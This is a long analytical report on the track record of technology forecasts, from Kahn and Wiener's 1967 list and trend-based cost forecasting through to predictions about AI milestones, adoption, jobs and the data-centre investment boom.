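The best-known collection is the list of 100 innovations in *The Year 2000* by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which Krugman used in his argument about the internet. Albright had a panel of experts rate all 100 for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analyzed forecasts from many sources to find which features were associated with accuracy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by a member of the same team, extended the work to population, the economy and other subjects. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked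 1990s predictions of what armies would have by 2020.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Eight experts on average rated it at least a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
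| Mullins | 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, 128 of them about technology | The event happened close to the predicted date | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast for 2020 | A proven prototype, a product on sale or a system in use anywhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% on average |

Accuracy rates for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%, largely because the studies used different rules for counting a forecast as correct. Fye and Mullins counted a forecast as "close" if it was off by no more than 30% of its length, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a 30-year forecast by nine. In 1972, for example, somebody predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. It reached that level around 2005, which is close under the 30% rule but wrong if you take the date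 literally.

Kott and Perconti asked an easier question. Their judges, ten senior US Army scientists, only had to decide whether a technology existed by 2020, so a forecast wasn't marked down if the technology arrived ten years early. Because the forecasts were about capability, an army didn't need to have adopted the technology in any numbers. Kott and Perconti also made some forecasts harder to satisfy by removing the original writers' caveats. Their sources included a novel, and some of the forecasts directly contradict each other. For example, one forecaster expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft by 2020, while another expected none on the ground or in the air.

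These percentages don't show whether the forecasters had the right amount of confidence. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Muehlhauser points out that Kahn and Wiener called their innovations "very likely" and apparently expected 90% to 95% of them. He considered a milder reading, but they had also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with chances of up to about 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 were likelier than that. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45. Giving every innovation a 50% chance would have produced a much better score of 0.25.

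The studies also don't count underpredictions properly. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they ignored technologies that appeared without being forecast, and call this a profound limitation of their own work and the field. A country could prepare for all 81 technologies and still lose a war because of one that nobody forecast.

### Which forecasts did best?

In three of the studies, forecasts about computing and communications were more accurate than others. Albright's panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in that field correct, and no more than about half in any of the other eight fields. One of the best-rated forecasts was "pervasive business use of computers", and the worst included human hibernation and digging mines with nuclear explosives. In Kott and Perconti's study, technologies for handling information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and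 armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why from their data.

Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and the trend was easy to see. Some computing forecasts may also have been easier to satisfy because Kahn and Wiener did not define "pervasive". But vagueness can't be the whole reason, because they were vague about many other subjects too.

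In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report and nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation survey. The experts may have done badly because of the questions RAND asked them. However, New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that forecasts based on numerical trends also did better than those based on opinion when the team behind Fye's study enlarged its sample to 1,055 forecasts.

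The results don't support Mullins's further conclusion that every method beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. After outliers were removed, the experts succeeded 17% of the time. Mullins tested whether each method was worse than guessing, and took a lack of proof that it was worse as a sign that it was better.

### Is Amara's law true?

Roy Amara said that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, a claim now known as Amara's law. If it also holds for dates, short-range forecasts should mostly give dates that are too early, and long-range forecasts dates that are too late.

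Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. This is evidence against a general tendency to expect things too soon. It doesn't settle whether Amara's law holds, though, because short-range forecasts that were too early could cancel out long-range forecasts that were too late.

Mullins's sample is a better test of the second half of the law because it contains only forecasts of ten years or more. If the law held, these forecasts would have predicted events later than they happened. As a group, though, they showed no bias toward early or late, and the errors showed no trend as the forecasts got longer. Only the expert forecasts fit Amara's law, with events happening about six years earlier than predicted on average, but that result rests on 19 events. Some of the RAND experts' predictions also seem to describe things that already existed,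 such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers, which armies already had in 1942. Such mistakes could exaggerate how much the experts underestimated the pace of change.

A more serious problem is that nobody can measure a timing error for something that never happened. Suppose someone predicts three inventions for 2000. One arrives in 1995, one in 2005 and one never. The two measurable errors average zero, although two of the three predictions were too optimistic. In Mullins's main analysis, only 236 of 423 forecasts could be matched to an event with a known date. The balance between early and late errors therefore applies only to predictions that eventually came true, and most of the others were probably too optimistic.

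Amara was also talking about the effects of technology, while these studies mostly checked when predicted events happened. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examined both kinds of prediction, all made by Americans in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. A forecaster could correctly predict the year the home computer would arrive and still be badly wrong about how it would change office work.

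So Amara's law does poorly as a rule about dates. It may still be right about the effects of technologies that succeed, as the slow reorganisation of factories around electric motors suggests. Testing it properly would require a large set of short-range and long-range forecasts about effects, collected before anyone knew which technologies would succeed.

### How much depends on the judge?

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has often claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. The figure comes from his own review of 147 predictions, in which he counted 115 as correct and 12 more as essentially correct because they were only a year or two out. An article repeating the 86% claim cited a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. A software engineer checked that list and put his accuracy at 7%.

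The two reviews covered different lists of predictions, so the difference in judges does not explain the whole gap. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to rate the predictions in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). They judged about two-fifths of the predictions for 2009 true or mostly true, but only about a quarter of those for 2019. These ratings seem more trustworthy than Kurzweil's own because the volunteers had no reputation at stake and Armstrong could average their opinions.

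Some of Kurzweil's forecasts can be judged with little dispute. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would add more than a year annually within ten years. The true rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it did not accelerate as he expected. By 2016 he had moved his predicted date to 2029.

The engineer also scored other well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, while Steve Yegge, a programmer who made predictions about his own industry, got about 50%. The engineer concluded that accurate forecasters know their subjects in depth and study their mistakes. This is plausible, but the engineer had chosen Yegge because he remembered him as a good forecaster. Wise, who did not select people for their past success, found that specific expertise made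 no difference to accuracy and that general technical expertise helped a little at most.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, judged futurists less harshly in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had asked a research firm, Arb, to collect and score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A little under half of the predictions that Arb could score had come true. Kahn and Wiener had a similar success rate, which Muehlhauser considered evidence of gross overconfidence. The two verdicts differ partly because Karnofsky was asking whether it is hopeless to think about the distant future. Someone who gets 45% of difficult predictions right has shown that it isn't hopeless, but was still overconfident if they sounded 90% sure.

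Muehlhauser doubts that anyone can learn much from these records. A forecast from 1964 said that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Most forecasters also knew that nobody planned to check their forecasts, so they had little reason to be careful. Above all, we don't know how hard the predictions were, because hardly anyone asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time. If those people would also have got 45% of Kahn and Wiener's list right, the professionals' expertise didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

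These are good reasons not to treat 45% or 76% as the accuracy of technology forecasts in general. They matter less for comparisons within a study, where the same judges apply the same rules. Computing forecasts, for example, did better than others under three different sets of rules.

### Should you trust someone who predicted a big hit?

A simple model explains Denrell and Fang's finding that a spectacular success can be a sign of poor judgement.

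Suppose two people forecast how well 10,000 new products will do. The products' true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any score above 2 is a big hit, so about 228 products will be big hits. Both forecasters see the same early score for each product, which is the true score plus random noise with the same standard deviation. Half of the variation in early scores is therefore noise, so the best forecast is half the early score. The careful forecaster makes that forecast, while the bold one predicts that each product's true score will equal its early score.

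| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Big hits predicted | 23 | 786 |
| Of these, correct | 14 | 145 |
| Of these, wrong | 9 | 641 |
| Average squared error, all products | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The bold forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many big hits, despite being worse overall. If newspapers report only the correct predictions, readers will hear about the bold forecaster ten times as often. Denrell and Fang found something similar in the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters, where the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record.

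The bold forecaster might still make a good venture capitalist if the successes earned enough to cover the failures. But more than four out of five of this person's earlier predictions were wrong, which matters to anyone deciding whether to believe the next one.

### What predicts best?

The most promising method is to find a steady trend in cost or performance and extend it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for studies that had tested this method by making a forecast from part of the data and checking it against the rest. Of 5,498 articles, only 25 qualified. In one, researchers used the features of tanks introduced up to 1978 to predict when later models would appear, and were wrong by 3.3 years on average. In another, the number of transistors on computer chips from 2014 to 2018 stayed within the range that researchers had forecast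 from earlier data.

No method performed best in every test, and some of the tests were tiny. One, on a type of light-emitting diode, had ten data points in total. Researchers who invent a method also tend to publish when it beats the alternatives, so the 25 studies probably make trend forecasting look somewhat better than it is.

The two simplest methods are versions of Moore's law and Wright's law. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. If it falls 20% per doubling, a product that cost $100 will cost about $51 after three doublings. Tsai and colleagues describe a comparison across 62 technologies in which, over longer periods, production predicted prices better than time did. But a forecaster who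 uses Wright's law must first predict how much companies will produce.

Trend forecasts can also come with an honest margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2016), whose work Tsai and colleagues summarise, tested a method for this on 53 technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. In the simplest version, with independent shocks of variance K² and a trend estimated from m past yearly changes, the error τ years ahead has variance

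K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from new shocks adding up, and the second from misjudging the trend, which adds the same error every year. If the forecaster estimates the trend from five past changes, the variance is 10K² after five years and 100K² after 20, so the typical error is about three times as large by then.

Farmer and Lafond expected the cost of solar panels to keep falling by about 10% a year, reaching a sixth of its 2013 level by 2030. They also gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. This forecast is more useful to a buyer than a confident claim that solar power will be cheap, because it includes both the likely price and the risk.

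Solar power also shows how badly experts can do when they ignore a trend. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from the large economic models that governments use for climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts with simple trend models for six energy technologies. The models were more accurate, although both usually underestimated progress.

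Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins's figures don't support the first part, since about two-thirds of the events predicted from numerical trends eventually happened, compared with only a third of those predicted by experts. The RAND survey may again explain the experts' low rate. Experts are still needed to spot when a trend is about to break, for instance because engineers are approaching a physical limit that doesn't show in past prices.

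Many technologies have no trend that helps forecasters. The price of coal has gone up and down for 150 years without a lasting decline, and nuclear power did not become steadily cheaper as its promoters expected in the 1950s. Even a reliable cost trend doesn't show whether people will adopt a technology. Tsai and colleagues left out studies of adoption, so their evidence is only about how good or cheap a technology becomes. In 2012 a forecaster could have used past prices to estimate when a tiny camera and display would cost under $100, but not to predict whether people would wear them on their faces.

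## How have predictions about AI fared so far?

People have been predicting when AI will reach particular milestones for almost 70 years, and the early predictions were much too optimistic. In 1957 the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after their deadline. The theorem also came decades late, regardless of which one you count as important. More recently, forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

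### Exams and theorems

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people whose forecasts had been very accurate in earlier tournaments) took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions turned out. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI then achieved.

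| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

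The four results are closer to one surprise than four, because they all depended on the rapid improvement of large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. But the forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

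The institute also surveys a standing group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low estimates pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One wrote that current AI seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". In June 2025, the president of the institute that awards the prizes had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

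In November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, an AI-assisted proof settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. One such event doesn't refute a 10% forecast, but after the results of the 2022 tournament, it is hard to attribute this one to bad luck. The experts' base rate was accurate, but it came from a period when only humans were working on the problems.

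Some of the low forecasts may have been better than they look. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and several forecasters said this made the 2027 date almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. Even someone who expected a proof in 2026 could reasonably have given a low forecast.

AI has settled other problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many planning and scheduling problems, no fast method can find even a good approximate answer. The proof was part of a batch in which OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000. It therefore made no publishable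 progress on about nine in ten, though progress on 372 would be extraordinary for a single mathematician.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

The most quoted overprediction about AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

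Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2025 American programmes offered more than 1,200 new training places in diagnostic radiology, a record. Hinton was partly right about capability, because AI soon matched radiologists in tests at spotting particular diseases on a scan. But a program that finds pneumonia may miss a broken rib, and radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. But his advice was about careers, and a student who followed it would have missed out on a well-paid job.

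Executives made even bolder forecasts about driverless cars.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Ford | 2016 | Large numbers of driverless taxis by 2021 | None, and the company Ford backed to develop them closed in 2022 |
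| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Almost none did |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Private car ownership will all but end in big US cities by 2025 | Most households there still own cars |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None |

Driverless taxis now exist. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who follows the industry closely, reports that Waymo was operating in five big US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten by the end of 2026, but that it stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Its only serious American rival, Amazon's Zoox, is far behind. Brin was three years too early about the first rides, and Zimmer's prediction about car ownership still shows no sign of coming true.

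### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions, with dates, about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many readers thought the predictions very pessimistic. Eight years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic".

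Brooks predicted that tourists would be taking short trips into space more than once a week by the end of 2026. In the middle of that year he conceded, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that this would not happen because both companies in the business had paused their flights. He had also expected some large city to reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, and thinks that date is now "in grave danger". He also acknowledges that he failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years and more than 500 times in the next eight.

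Most of his predictions give only the earliest year in which something might happen. He said, for example, that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, but a prediction of "not before 2040" would have been right too. Such predictions, like Sergeant Finley's forecasts of no tornado, are easy to get right, so a long run of successes is less impressive than it sounds.

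Brooks also judges his own predictions generously in at least two cases. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction. But they are a form of deep learning, as his own explanation of how they work shows. He also predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo has offered this to anyone in San Francisco since 2024.

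In 2025, Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like Waymo. He argues that the cars don't really drive themselves, because remote staff advise them and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. A power cut in December 2025 gives his point some support. It left San Francisco's traffic lights dark, and many Waymos blocked junctions while they waited for a person to confirm what they should do. But passengers do ride in a car with no driver, and the prediction didn't mention remote helpers. It seems fairer to say that the prediction underestimated progress by about eight years.

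### How many firms use AI?

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* reported in August 2024 that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% early in the year. About the same share planned to use it in the coming months.

The figure came from a Census Bureau survey. The bureau has since changed its question twice, so the numbers below can be compared only where the wording is the same.

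| What firms said they had used AI for | Date | Share of US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| Producing goods or services | Mid-2024 | 5.1% |
| Producing goods or services | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| Any business function | Mid-November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Any business function, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

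The figures for 2023 and late 2025 come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the later ones from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the broader wording captures simple tasks such as drafting emails. The third wording follows an executive order that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence". In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) wondered whether this change would affect the answers, but so far it has made little visible difference.

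The small decline that The Economist noticed in 2024 came just before a long rise. The share roughly doubled under the old question, then grew by 42% in less than a year under the new one. If use in the narrow sense had grown at the same pace, it would now be about 14%, nearly three times the figure in the column. The raw figures suggest a fivefold rise since the column appeared, but that overstates the growth, because the first change of wording alone added about seven points.

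Commentators drew a similar conclusion from another dip a year later. In September 2025, Fortune's *Is the AI bubble about to burst?* reported that AI use among the largest firms had fallen from 13.5% to about 12%, though it said this might be a blip. In November, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* called demand "surprisingly flimsy". According to Willison's averages, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI in some part of the business by October 2026, up from about 30% in February.

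Measures that count firms differently give much higher figures. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the census with two of them. Among business customers of the payments company Ramp, 55.9% paid for AI in September 2026. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly. Most American firms have only a few employees, while over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

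In 2023, Gartner predicted that by 2026 more than 80% of organisations would have used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code) through models, programming interfaces or working applications, up from under 5%, the Dutch trade publication Computable reported at the time. That prediction looks about right compared with McKinsey's figure, but far too high compared with the census figure. Gartner didn't define "organisations" precisely enough to settle which comparison is the right one.

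### Faster than the internet?

Individuals took up generative AI quickly. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) compares it with earlier technologies, measuring each from the launch of its first mass-market product. Workers adopted generative AI for their jobs faster than they had adopted the PC, and its lead over both the PC and the internet was wider when home use was included. A Harvard Gazette article on the research (2024) reported that the internet had reached 20% of people after two years and the PC after three. Generative AI had reached about 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 within two years of ChatGPT's release. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 61.8%, according to the accompanying data series, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

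The comparison is somewhat skewed in AI's favor. A PC cost thousands of dollars, while anybody with a phone could try ChatGPT for free, so AI benefited from complementary technologies that the earlier technologies had to wait for. Many people also use AI lightly. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used it at work in the past week, but only 10% used it every working day. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

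Gartner's hype cycle gave little idea of this growth. It put generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023 and just past the peak in 2024. Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype* notes that generative AI was in the trough of disillusionment in 2025. Over half of working-age Americans were already using it that year, far above Linden and Fenn's 5% limit for that stage. In May 2026 Chi-gyu Hwang of Digital Today reported that Gartner had assessed 30 kinds of generative AI technology and put none on the plateau. Gartner writes for companies, many of which had disappointing trials, so its placements may describe its clients' mood quite well, but they don't show how many people use the technology.

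### Jobs and productivity

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, once widely used, could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year.

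The latest official figures are not enough to show which forecast is right. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That is above the 1.5% average from 2004 to 2019, but well below the roughly 3% you would get by adding Goldman's figure to that average. It is also at the low end of the past two years' range, although more firms were using AI than ever. Acemoglu's effect would be too small to see in these figures.

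More detailed evidence suggests a small gain in productivity. Workers in Bick, Blandin and Deming's surveys reported saving time equal to 1.4% of all working hours, though some may not have used that time for more work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that productivity grew faster in industries where more people used AI, in both Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth, and those industries may simply be better at adopting anything new.

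Predictions of mass unemployment have a longer history. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Many readers took this as a forecast of job losses, but Frey and Osborne were estimating only what machines could do. American employers added about 20 million jobs in the next ten years. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which means by 2030 at the latest.

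Most firms say that AI hasn't changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok reports that in a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms saw no effect on staffing in the past six months, 2.3% had more staff because of AI and 2.0% had fewer. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. The earlier results are somewhat suspect, since slightly more firms reported a change in staff because of AI than reported using it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

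Counts of firms can hide losses in particular jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. If AI caused this, young programmers are right to worry, though the decline is still far from what Amodei described.

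### Too low on capability, too early on effects?

Since 2022, people have underestimated what language models can do, but they have not underestimated driverless cars or robots that help old people wash or get out of bed. Brooks thought such robots possible from 2028 and now expects them much later.

The kind of task probably matters more than whether the forecaster had something to sell. A computer can check a proof in seconds, so developers can train a model on a vast number of attempts, but a car has to cope with fog, roadworks and a fire engine coming the wrong way. Motive is another possible explanation, since the executives who forecast driverless cars had something to sell and the tournament's forecasters did not. But those forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, and Brooks, who had been trying to counter the hype, was too optimistic about robots.

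AI forecasts also look more cautious than they were because we can score overly cautious predictions sooner than overly optimistic ones. If a proof predicted for 2040 arrives in 2026, we see the error immediately, but if a robot butler predicted for 2040 is late, we won't know until 2040. The tournament's questions about tests largely avoid this problem because they had fixed dates, but forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis don't.

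There is less evidence about predictions of AI's effects. Hinton and Zimmer were clearly too early, and none of the economic effects these forecasters predicted has arrived early. But the most important forecasts, including Goldman's and Amodei's, still have years to run. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey made forecasts that can be tested sooner. They expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. It should be possible to tell by early 2029 which group was closer.

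## How should a new claim about AI be judged?

Many people judge a claim about AI by comparing it with an older technology, and their conclusion often depends on which one they choose. People who think of the internet expect AI to change daily life after a few early setbacks, while people who think of Google Glass or cryptocurrency expect it to disappoint. Each comparison has a reasonable case for it and at least one major fact against it.

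### Which technology does AI resemble?

AI resembles the internet in how quickly people took it up, how many industries can use it and how fast it got cheaper. *Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 guide for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites an OpenAI employee's figure that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months. Solar power took almost 40 years to get that much cheaper. But AI also produces work of its own, which the internet never did. For example, AI has written proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, whereas the internet helped mathematicians share proofs. People who judge AI by comparing it to the internet may therefore expect too little of it.

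The comparison with cryptocurrency is mainly about money. Investors have bid up AI companies hoping for enormous profits, and CFG notes that some businesses advertise themselves as AI companies while using hardly any AI, much as some added "blockchain" to their names in 2017. But customers pay for AI in order to use it, and bitcoin never had comparable sales. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and then at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Growth may have slowed since. Fortune (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue, about $50 billion a year, had hardly changed in two months.

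Glass looked wonderful in a staged demonstration but was little use on an ordinary day. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can disappoint in the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the office of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. But Glass never found many users, while the share of working-age Americans who use generative AI has kept rising and is now well over half. That would be unusual for a product that was good only in demonstrations.

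### Is the data-centre boom another dot-com bubble?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest a combined total of up to $740 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and their chips, according to Fortune (October 2026). American telecom companies invested almost $120 billion in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. That was about 1.2% of the US economy, and $740 billion is a little over 2% of today's. The comparison is rough, since some of the new money goes abroad and Amazon's share includes warehouses, but the AI boom is clearly larger.

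In early 2025 CFG argued that AI had a stronger financial basis than the dot-com companies had, because the big providers already had large revenues and more demand than they could serve. Revenues have grown since then, but OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web (November 2026). The telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay their cables, while the four big spenders on AI can draw on very profitable older businesses. But Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they bring in, according to The Next Web (October 2026).

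A financial crash and a lasting transformation can both happen because investors need a particular company to earn enough by a particular date, and users don't. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years. They earn $5 billion after running costs in the first year, and growing demand raises this by 40% every year, to about $19 billion in the fifth. The five-year total is still only about $55 billion, so the company loses almost half its money even though demand grew every year.

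A crash in AI would leave less behind than the telecom crash did, because chips, unlike cables, become outdated within several years, though the buildings and power lines would last. A crash could also slow AI progress, since the companies that train the most advanced models depend on investors' money. A fall in share prices would therefore be a reason to expect slower progress for a while, but not to doubt that existing models still work.

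### Can any past technology be a fair guide?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think past technologies are a good guide to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They argue that inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

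*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI's effects would still take a long time even if it learned to improve itself. Many limits on its power lie outside the software, so it couldn't remove them by redesigning itself. A hospital, for example, would still have to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. As evidence that predicting what AI can do is different from predicting its effects, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described what he expected AI to be like in 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects were mostly wrong, as he has conceded.

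Their position is imprecise because "decades" could mean two or six, and they gave no probabilities. They also call the core of their thesis a very weak claim, which makes it easier to accept but less useful for predicting when changes will happen.

Their opponents reply that AI, unlike any earlier technology, can speed up its own development. As CFG points out, it can help design chips, produce training data and find more efficient methods. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that the Princeton essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether it is right.

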